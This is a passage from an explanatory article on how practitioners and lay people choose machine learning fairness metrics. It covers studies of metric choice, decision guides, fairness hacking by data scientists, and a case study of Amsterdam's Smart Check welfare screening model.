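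Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One, who had worked with a Covid-19 dataset, said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The model in the running example would pass this test because its predictions are correct for 81% of people. A model that was correct for 96% of group B but only 66% of group A would also pass.

Specialists also confuse fairness metrics. The paper's introduction correctly treats demographic parity and statistical parity as two names for the same metric, but its background section calls it "highly unlikely" that a model could satisfy both.

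Differences in who took part help reconcile the two accounts of current practice. Boufaied and colleagues deliberately left fairness out of their recruitment messages, so they reached people with no particular interest in it, including one who said he was hearing about it for the first time. Several studies behind the more optimistic review interviewed specialists in fairness or responsible AI. Some of the 26 participants also worked on systems where demographic metrics may not have applied, including one who described fairness as predicting traffic equally well on all types of road.

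When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 practitioners left it out of their decisions, six treated it as negotiable and four considered it a core value. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, seniority levels or regions, and concluded that the problem is industry-wide. They may be right, but 26 people across 23 countries are too few to rule out regional differences.

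### Good enough for the business

Experts face some of the same pressures. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 specialists in machine learning fairness from universities and industry. They identified three constraints on evaluating fairness in companies: the need to balance competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to get colleagues to support the work. These constraints lead to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

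An insurer's data scientist might believe that false positive rates matter most but lack the data to calculate them. Reporting precision instead could be reasonable, but to an outsider it would look the same as choosing precision because it was the first metric in the tutorial.

A useful test for distinguishing satisficing from taking a toolkit at face value is whether the data scientist can name the metric they would have preferred and what prevented them from using it. Some participants who took toolkits at face value had no preferred metric. An expert who satisfices has one but settles for another, and can improve on that compromise when better data arrive.

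Smith (2025) defends this kind of incremental progress in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a dissertation that includes these expert interviews. The defense draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's distinction between ideal justice and step-by-step improvement. The argument is convincing as long as somebody eventually takes the next step. If nobody records why a metric was only second best, the company may still be using it years after the original obstacle has gone.

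### Choosing after seeing the results

A data scientist can calculate many metrics and report only one that the model passes. Researchers call this fairness hacking, after "p-hacking", in which a scientist tries many analyses and publishes only one that gives a statistically significant result. Toolkits make fairness hacking easy because they calculate many metrics at once.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing any one fairness test. If a company runs six independent tests, the model's chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company looking for a pass could run more than six tests. In Majumder and colleagues' comparison of 26 metrics, even the dataset with the worst results passed about six.

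The company can also keep the metric and change the groups. Say group A is customers under 40 and group B is customers over 60, and the model flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The ratio is 0.67, which fails the Aequitas test. Suppose there are also another 1,000 customers between 40 and 60, and the model flags 30% of them. If the company puts them in group B, the model flags 25% of that group, compared with 30% of group A. The ratio rises to 0.83 and the model passes, although it flags the same customers as before.

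Some practitioners in the hospital study calculated every metric and accepted the model once an arbitrary one looked good. Even without any intent to deceive, this has much the same effect as deliberately choosing a metric that makes the model look good. Copying a metric from a tutorial is less vulnerable to this problem, since the tutorial's author couldn't have known which metrics the model would pass. None of the studies described here measured how often practitioners choose a metric after seeing the results.

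Written reasons would make this easier to detect, but teams often don't record them. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, and ten said their organizations didn't formally document fairness requirements. Deng, Balayn and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in which a team's poor documentation of how it chose its metrics made the results ambiguous and the model's outputs hard to explain.

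Academic researchers don't reliably choose metrics any better. According to Smith, machine learning researchers rarely develop metrics with close attention to the social context or with input from the people most affected. More often, they adopt a standard definition and assume that it applies. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and counted which metrics researchers used, but these counts can't show whether the researchers had good reasons for their choices.

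Toolkits also spread thresholds without the reasoning behind them. Watkins and Chen (2024) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that building the four-fifths rule into popular toolkits has increased the potential for harm by erasing legal nuances.

The simplest protection is to write down the metric, the groups, the threshold and the reasons, along with any answers to a decision guide, before running the audit. Once the result is known, it is easy to work backward to answers in the guide that fit it.

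### Whether decision guides help

Ruf and Detyniecki present the Fairness Compass as making the choice of metric "a simple, straightforward procedure". To test a claim like this, researchers would have some people choose a metric with a guide and others without one, then compare the results. None of the practitioner studies described here made this comparison. Controlled experiments of any kind are rare in this field. Deng, Balayn and colleagues counted two among their 161 studies, which covered privacy, transparency and other topics as well as fairness, while 106 used interviews.

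Some researchers have involved practitioners in designing a guide. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) describes the early stages of a decision framework for recommender systems, which its developers were revising in response to interviews with practitioners. Smith's dissertation includes a study that involved building a prototype and interviewing practitioners at Spotify. Studies like these can show where users get stuck and which questions they misunderstand, but not whether users make better choices than they would with a plain list of definitions.

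A proper test wouldn't be especially difficult to run. Researchers could give everyone the same tutoring case, including the data and a statement of what the school cares about. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get a decision tree, and the other half would get the same metrics with definitions but no tree. Everyone would choose a metric and explain the choice before seeing any results, and judges who didn't know who had used the tree would rate the explanations.

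The test would need more people than most of these studies had. Among the novices in the hospital study, four of ten didn't take the toolkit at face value. If a decision tree raised the share of people who gave a good reason from 40% to 70%, researchers would need about 84 participants, 42 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller improvement would require many more.

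Researchers who test decision trees should measure how confident users are and whether they can describe a case in which their chosen metric would mislead them. A tree could easily make users more confident without helping them understand the metric. It could also make them agree more often without making them right, because everyone who gives the same answers reaches the same endpoint, even if the tree contains a mistake. Giving some participants the Aequitas tree and others the Fairness Compass would help researchers distinguish agreement from good judgment, since the two guides can lead to different metrics.

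## What people without technical training choose and understand

The people who choose a fairness metric at work are seldom the people who are investigated, tutored or turned down based on the model's output. Some researchers would give the choice to those people, along with experts in the field where the model is used, such as recruiters for a hiring model. One reason is that data scientists have no special authority to make value judgments for other people. Another is that the people affected may know more about their own circumstances. For example, an immigrant may know better than a bank's data scientist how hard it is to build a credit record in a new country.

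There are serious objections to letting people without technical training choose the metric. They may pick one that doesn't do what they think it does, or one that happens to suit them. A majority may also share the prejudice the metric is supposed to detect.

Studies of public preferences haven't found a clear favorite among fairness metrics. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), demographic parity matched most participants' choices better than the other definitions did, for both crime and cancer prediction. But *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) describes interviews about predicting child maltreatment in which social workers and people with children slightly preferred equalized odds.

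People may also not fully understand the metric they are choosing. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, showed each of 349 adults one fairness rule for a hiring manager to follow, then asked questions about it. The average score was 53% on questions that mostly had only two possible answers. Participants' confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores. Those who understood a rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it, so some support for a metric may come from people who don't understand it.

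### Eight metrics and a custom option

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let people without AI training do the whole job of a fairness auditor in *I think this is fair*, a study first released in September 2025. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher, examining a model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad based on 20 features. Participants picked the features they thought mattered for fairness, chose a metric for each and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. They could use any of eight metrics or describe their own.

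The researchers recruited 30 people and analyzed the choices of 26. The other four cared about which features the model should use to judge whether someone can repay, not whether its results were fair. The table counts the 128 feature-metric pairs and the people who chose them.

| Metric | Pairs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 13 |
| Custom definition | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
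| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

The study's version of counterfactual fairness changes one attribute, holds every other feature fixed and reports the share of people whose prediction stays the same:

Score = people with the same prediction before and after the change / all people

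If a bank switches the recorded sex of 1,000 applicants and 950 of them get the same rating as before, the score is 95%. One participant explained the metric's appeal as "a question of treating people the same".

A model that never receives an applicant's sex automatically scores 100% on this version, even if it relies on other features that reveal sex. The model in the running example could score 100% and still flag 30% of group A and 20% of group B. A stricter version uses a causal graph to change both the attribute and whatever it has influenced, such as income.

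Many participants seem to have wanted the model to ignore certain features. Fifteen were concerned about whether an applicant had registered a telephone number, and they most often chose counterfactual fairness as the metric for it. Participants selected 19 of the 20 features at least once, while researchers usually check only age, sex and foreign-worker status in this dataset.

Twenty of the 26 participants used more than one metric. One person chose consistency for credit history, a custom definition for the purpose of the loan, equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender. A decision guide that recommends one metric for the whole model does not allow for such a combination.

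The totals can mislead because a person who applied one metric to eight features counts eight times. Two people made 14 of the 20 choices of equal opportunity. All 28 custom definitions combined existing metrics. Five of them, from two people, joined equal opportunity with the true negative rate. If that means equal true negative rates, false positive rates must be equal too, and the result is equalized odds, which was already one of the eight metrics. Luo and colleagues judged from what participants said aloud that everyone understood the metrics, but they didn't test this.

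Participants also set strict limits, often 5% or less, compared with the 10 or 20% that auditors commonly allow. The sample was too small for such precision. Participants examined 200 applicants, 145 men and 55 women, and the model rated 86% of the men and 84% of the women as good. With groups of that size, a model that treated men and women identically in the long run would still show a gap of more than 5 percentage points nearly four times in ten.

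### Building a metric from parts

Several of the same researchers then gave people more freedom to define fairness. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, February 2026) reports on 18 participants who used the same credit dataset. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them, then turned this into something a computer could check. The study's software had four modules, and researchers wrote code on the spot for ideas it couldn't handle.

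| Module | What participants could do | Criteria of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Existing metrics | Choose features, divide people into groups and apply one of the eight metrics | 15 |
| Combinations | Join metrics with "and" or "or", give them weights, or name a second metric to use if the first can't be met | 8 |
| New outcome metrics | Build a probability from the prediction, the label and any features, then compare groups | 6 |
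| Rules for the model | Say which features may contribute, how much weight they may carry and which must matter most | 18 |

One participant wanted foreign workers to get the same treatment as other people with bad credit who had short loans. The resulting metric was:

P(rated good | bad credit, loan of 0–24 months, foreign worker) = P(rated good | bad credit, loan of 0–24 months, not a foreign worker)

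This is predictive equality restricted to short loans. An invented example shows what the restriction adds:

| Applicants with bad credit | Foreign workers rated good | Others rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of up to 24 months | 10 of 40 (25%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| Longer loans | 30 of 60 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All loans | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The model satisfies ordinary predictive equality exactly but fails the participant's metric by 15 points. It treats foreign workers with short loans less leniently than other applicants with short loans, but this difference disappears when longer loans are included.

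Translating a participant's wish into a formula can also introduce errors. According to the paper's text, the participant meant loans of up to one year, but the formula covers loans of up to two years. Using the one-year limit would change which people are compared and might change the result.

Only three of the six new outcome metrics, from two people, compared groups. The other three measured the model's overall false negative rate.

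All eight combinations used "and", so a model had to pass every part. One participant required both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender, which can conflict. If men and women differ in savings or employment, a model that ignores gender will usually approve them at different rates. The bank could equalize the rates with a separate threshold for each gender, but then some applicants' results would change if their recorded gender changed.

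The rules participants wrote for the model are the best evidence that the fixed list is too short. Twelve of the 18 participants wrote at least one. Ten of the 18 rules banned certain features from training, and others were more elaborate. One participant required the model to use credit history and savings, give no weight to gender or age, and give the most weight to credit history. No group fairness metric can express this, because group metrics measure only results. Such rules can't replace the metrics, though, because they have the same limitation as counterfactual fairness.

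Three of the software's four modules were for making something new, which may partly explain why participants invented 32 of the 47 criteria themselves. Even so, they were free to use the existing metrics and mostly found that those metrics didn't cover everything they cared about.

These participants also did well on a quiz at the end, averaging 88.9 out of 100. The score is weaker evidence against the worry about understanding than it seems, because the quiz was multiple choice, the participants had just spent about an hour and a half with a researcher who could explain things, and 14 of the 18 had a university degree.

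### Finding the worst-off group without understanding why

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, released in September 2026, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues used a harder test and gave people less help. They built a dashboard called FairAware for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They recruited 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

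FairAware reports four metrics under plainer names. "Group balance" compares a group's rate of suggestions with the average rate, and "impact ratio" compares it with the most privileged group's rate. The other two are consistency and "what-if fairness", which is counterfactual fairness. The dashboard combines all four into an overall score, using weights the user can change. The job seekers in the data were artificial, and the researchers built in known disadvantages, such as fewer skills on average for women and people aged 54 or over.

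Participants chose an attribute and named the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) answered correctly. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. The remaining 14 were wrong, mostly because their answers were too vague. Only four of them named the wrong group.

Participants also took a test of understanding before and after the tasks:

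| Result | Figure | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Median test score before the tasks | 39.6% | |
| Median test score after the tasks | 43.2% | p = 0.041 for the change |
| Correlation between felt and tested understanding | 0.26 | p = 0.028 |
| Correlation between felt understanding and familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | p < 0.001 |
| Correlation between tested understanding and familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.20 | p = 0.098 |

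The median score rose by less than half a mark out of 12.5. The dashboard may not have caused the gain, because everyone took the same test twice and there was no comparison group. When analysed separately, the HR employees showed no significant improvement.

People who already felt comfortable with fairness metrics thought they understood FairAware, but they didn't score significantly better on the test. Test scores also didn't predict who found the worst-off group. Those who succeeded had spent longer on the task and were somewhat younger. Verheyden and colleagues explain that the dashboard shows which groups score worst, so a user can find the worst-off group without knowing what the metrics measure. This makes the tool useful for flagging possible problems, but people who can spot a low score aren't necessarily ready to choose between metrics.

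HR employees did no better than job seekers on any of the main measures, and those with more years of experience were no more likely to find the right group. These results give little support to the proposal to involve experts in the field.

The weighting of the test partly explains the low scores. Questions involving FairAware's overall score carried 72% of the marks, and questions about the definitions of metrics only 16%, so someone could understand demographic parity well and still do badly. But one pair of questions dealt directly with a metric. Before the tasks, 40 people picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. When they were next asked to explain the impact ratio in their own words, with the list still in view, 16 scored zero. A multiple-choice quiz like the one in the February study can therefore make understanding look much better than it is.

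### What a stated preference can prove

A person can object that a telephone number shouldn't affect a loan without understanding eight fairness metrics. That objection is good evidence of what the person values, and a list of metrics that can't express it is too short. But a person's choice of equalized odds over equal opportunity gives a bank little evidence of their values unless they know that equalized odds also compares groups' error rates among people who won't repay.

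These preferences are fragile, as the findings on demographic parity show. In 2019, researchers inferred preferences from choices between models, and demographic parity matched most people's choices. Nobody picked it in the 2025 study, where people read explanations of each metric, but two people included it in combinations a few months later. The scenarios and participants also differed, so these results don't show that the public has turned against demographic parity.

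The three recent studies cannot show what the public wants. The two credit studies had 26 and 18 participants, recruited largely through university channels, and 25 of the 26 had a degree. FairAware's sample was larger but consisted of people who take online studies for pay. No participant in any of the studies stood to lose a loan or a job. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow co-wrote all three.

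Even well-informed people would disagree. In the 2025 study, 21 of the 26 participants wanted to protect gender, but between them they used seven different options to do it. Luo and colleagues suggest adopting the most popular choice, negotiating, or trying to satisfy everyone. They acknowledge that a popular choice could repeat society's biases and that negotiations could end in deadlock. Trying to satisfy everyone is limited by mathematical conflicts between metrics.

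Verheyden and colleagues propose giving more weight to the views of people who pass a short test of understanding. This would stop people who are confidently wrong from swaying a group, but it could also give less say to the people with the most at stake. In Saha and colleagues' survey, people with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. A model that rates credit or screens job applicants may well do the most harm to people with little education.

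It would be better to use such a test to find out what still needs explaining. People could also start by saying how bad each kind of mistake is, as FairnessLab's users do. A data scientist could then work out which metric fits their answers, show them a case where it gives an uncomfortable result, and ask whether they still accept the metric. Data scientists should have to pass the same test, since some practitioners confuse fairness with accuracy.

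## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: one metric chosen on purpose

Few of the practitioners in those studies compared metrics and gave reasons for their choice, but Amsterdam's welfare department did both when it built a model to screen welfare applications. It chose one fairness metric, tested the model against it and corrected the bias it found. The city abandoned the model after a trial in 2023.

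The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. In the ordinary process, a caseworker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening and make fewer, more accurate referrals. The model scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and past benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features did not include sex, nationality or age.

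### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. Needless investigations harm people, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the model by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too narrowly focused on the efficiency of predictions rather than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

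That argument is partly right. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, and 40% of the flags are wrong in both. The false discovery rates are equal, even though 40 people in the first group and 200 in the second face a needless investigation. But a gap in false discovery rates suggests, as in the housing inspection example, that the city is investigating one group on weaker evidence, so it isn't only a matter of efficiency.

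The city's reason applies equally to the false positive rate, which is based on the same needless investigations. But the share is easier to measure. When the city tested Smart Check on recent applications, its investigators rechecked the ones the model had flagged, which provided enough information to calculate the share but not the rate.

### Whether a decision guide led to the choice

It is unclear whether the city took its metric from a guide. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (May 2022) reprints the Aequitas tree, and a user who answers "errors", "punitive" and "everyone" arrives at the false positive share. The handbook came out in the same month that the city first tested the model. But neither the city's public descriptions of Smart Check nor Lighthouse Reports' analysis attributes the choice to the handbook or the tree.

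Another team of data scientists at the City of Amsterdam did use the tree, and they describe how it helped them choose a metric for a model that prioritizes reports of illegal holiday rentals. They also considered investigations punitive but were most concerned about addresses where an investigation wasn't warranted, so they chose equal false positive rates. On the tree, only the answer to the last question separates their metric from Smart Check's.

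The handbook's version of the tree also includes a question about whether users trust their labels, and a "no" leads to counterfactual fairness. Smart Check's labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A team that answered "no" for that reason would not have arrived at the false positive share as its metric.

A team could also have missed the false positive share because it wasn't on their starting list. The metric is on the full Aequitas tree, and FairnessLab users can construct it by counting a wrongful investigation as the only harm. It is missing from the tree's early web version, from the six measures in Aequitas's standard audit and from the endpoints of the three longer guides.

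### The first model

Lighthouse Reports gives four metrics for the original model. The last column divides the figure for non-Dutch applicants by the figure for Dutch applicants.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

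Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on three of the metrics, but Dutch applicants are worse off on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them are wrong. The ratio between the two groups' false discovery rates is also the only one of the four ratios within the 0.8 to 1.25 range that Aequitas accepts. If the city had chosen the false discovery rate, it might have seen no need to correct the model, or it might have tried to help Dutch applicants.

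The handbook could have caused a similar mistake. It gives TP / (TP + FP) as the formula for equalized odds, but that is the formula for precision. Precision in this model is 60% for Dutch applicants and 67% for non-Dutch applicants, a much smaller gap than in false positive rates.

The metrics also reveal the base rates, because dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group without the outcome:

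- Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%
- Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%

These rates seem to describe people the city had already chosen to investigate, because they are far too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

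If so, the gap in base rates may reflect the caseworkers' behavior as much as the applicants'. The city also tested its existing process for bias and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem, and the Dutch base rate in the training data would be lower even if both groups made errors equally often. A model trained on such data could learn to flag non-Dutch applicants more often.

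The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be false positives than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be false positives than women.

### Reweighting the training data

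The city responded by reweighting the past cases in the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more weight to those whose cases hadn't. It did the opposite for Western applicants.

Here is an invented example of the standard version of this method. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones merited investigation, which is half of all cases. Each of the 60 non-Western cases that merited investigation gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the other 40 gets 50/40, or 1.25. Each of the 40 Western cases that merited investigation gets 1.25, and each of the other 60 gets 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group merited investigation, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors.

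This method equalizes base rates in the training data rather than directly targeting the false positive share, so the city still had to check whether the gap in that share had closed. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

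But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports describes the improvement as one in the false positive "rate", although the city's target was the share. Equal shares don't imply equal rates. With the base rates above, they would leave the false positive rate 1.31 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

Unequal base rates prevent all four gaps from closing unless the model makes no false positives, but all four can still shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it also calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Suppose the city had altered the first model to flag 34.58% of non-Dutch applicants and be wrong about 39.60% of those it flagged, the same rates as for Dutch applicants. The first three gaps in the table would disappear, and the non-Dutch false positive rate would fall from 43.88% to 34.0%,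 closer to the Dutch rate. However, the model would find 35% of the non-Dutch cases that merited investigation, down from 59%.

Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased the difference. Lighthouse Reports labels this comparison "False Positive Rate" too, so it is unclear which of the two metrics it used. The city had tried to correct only for nationality bias, and it hadn't noticed the problem for parents because its own bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children.

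### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April through August 2023 according to the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, or from June through August according to Lighthouse Reports. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

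The bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations went up instead of down and were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

A gap of 22% would pass the Aequitas test, since a ratio of 1.22 is below 1.25. The holiday-rental team used the same range for its false positive rates. The 22% gap could also be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. A 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points, and chance would be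 less likely to explain the gap.

### Which problems came from the metric

The chosen metric met one of the city's needs by revealing a bias against non-Dutch applicants in the first model and a bias in the other direction during the pilot. Its main weakness is that it depends on base rates, so a model that balances false positive shares on old cases can lose that balance on new applicants, even if its error rates for each group stay the same.

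That weakness doesn't explain the reversal, though. If the reweighted model had equal shares on data with the base rates above, moving to applicants with equal base rates would have put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage again. Base rates alone could put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage only if the non-Dutch rate were much higher. For example, if 7% of Dutch applications merited investigation, more than 29% of non-Dutch ones would have to. Probably the false positive rates changed, or the sample was too small to show the true pattern.

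A different problem was that the labels may have been wrong. If staff disagreed about what merited investigation, some cases the city counted as false positives may have been correct flags, and vice versa. Any metric that counts errors would have reflected those mistakes. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that historical data would carry over historical biases.

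The threshold was probably too low as well. The city trained the model on data in which problems were common, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of new applications do, and nothing else differs. The odds for an applicant with a score of 0.56 are then

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. The model would be flagging many people who were very unlikely to have made a serious error. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the new bias harder to explain. A higher threshold would reduce needless investigations overall without necessarily dividing them evenly.

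The applicants may also have differed from the people in the training data in ways that affected the groups differently. The published results aren't enough to distinguish this from chance or from changes in how staff judged the flagged cases.

### Why the city stopped

The city's account of the pilot is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It called the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of performance deserves more weight because it comes with a published dataset. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts, because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot and nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

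The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because a gap in the results doesn't prove that the model discriminates. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. In April 2024, the council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

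No audit of 1,600 applications could provide certainty, and the caseworkers' process didn't meet that standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping meant going back to a process with its own biases. His criticism is fair as a comparison between the two systems, but the city had little reason to keep paying for a model whose advantages it couldn't demonstrate.

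Some critics would have rejected the model regardless of its metrics. The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients and advised the city, called for the project to end in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. In response, the city removed some features, including age, but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off.

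Nobody can test that warning with the data the city released. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent code for the city to run and received only totals, as it explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The totals cover eight attributes, including sex, Dutch citizenship and parenthood, but no combinations of them. Lighthouse Reports also had to trust the city's calculations. It saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

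In 2024, the city planned to look for bias in its human process. A draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would produce labels for people whom neither a caseworker nor a model had singled out. With enough of these labels, the city could estimate each group's real base rate and compare false positive rates as well as false positive shares.
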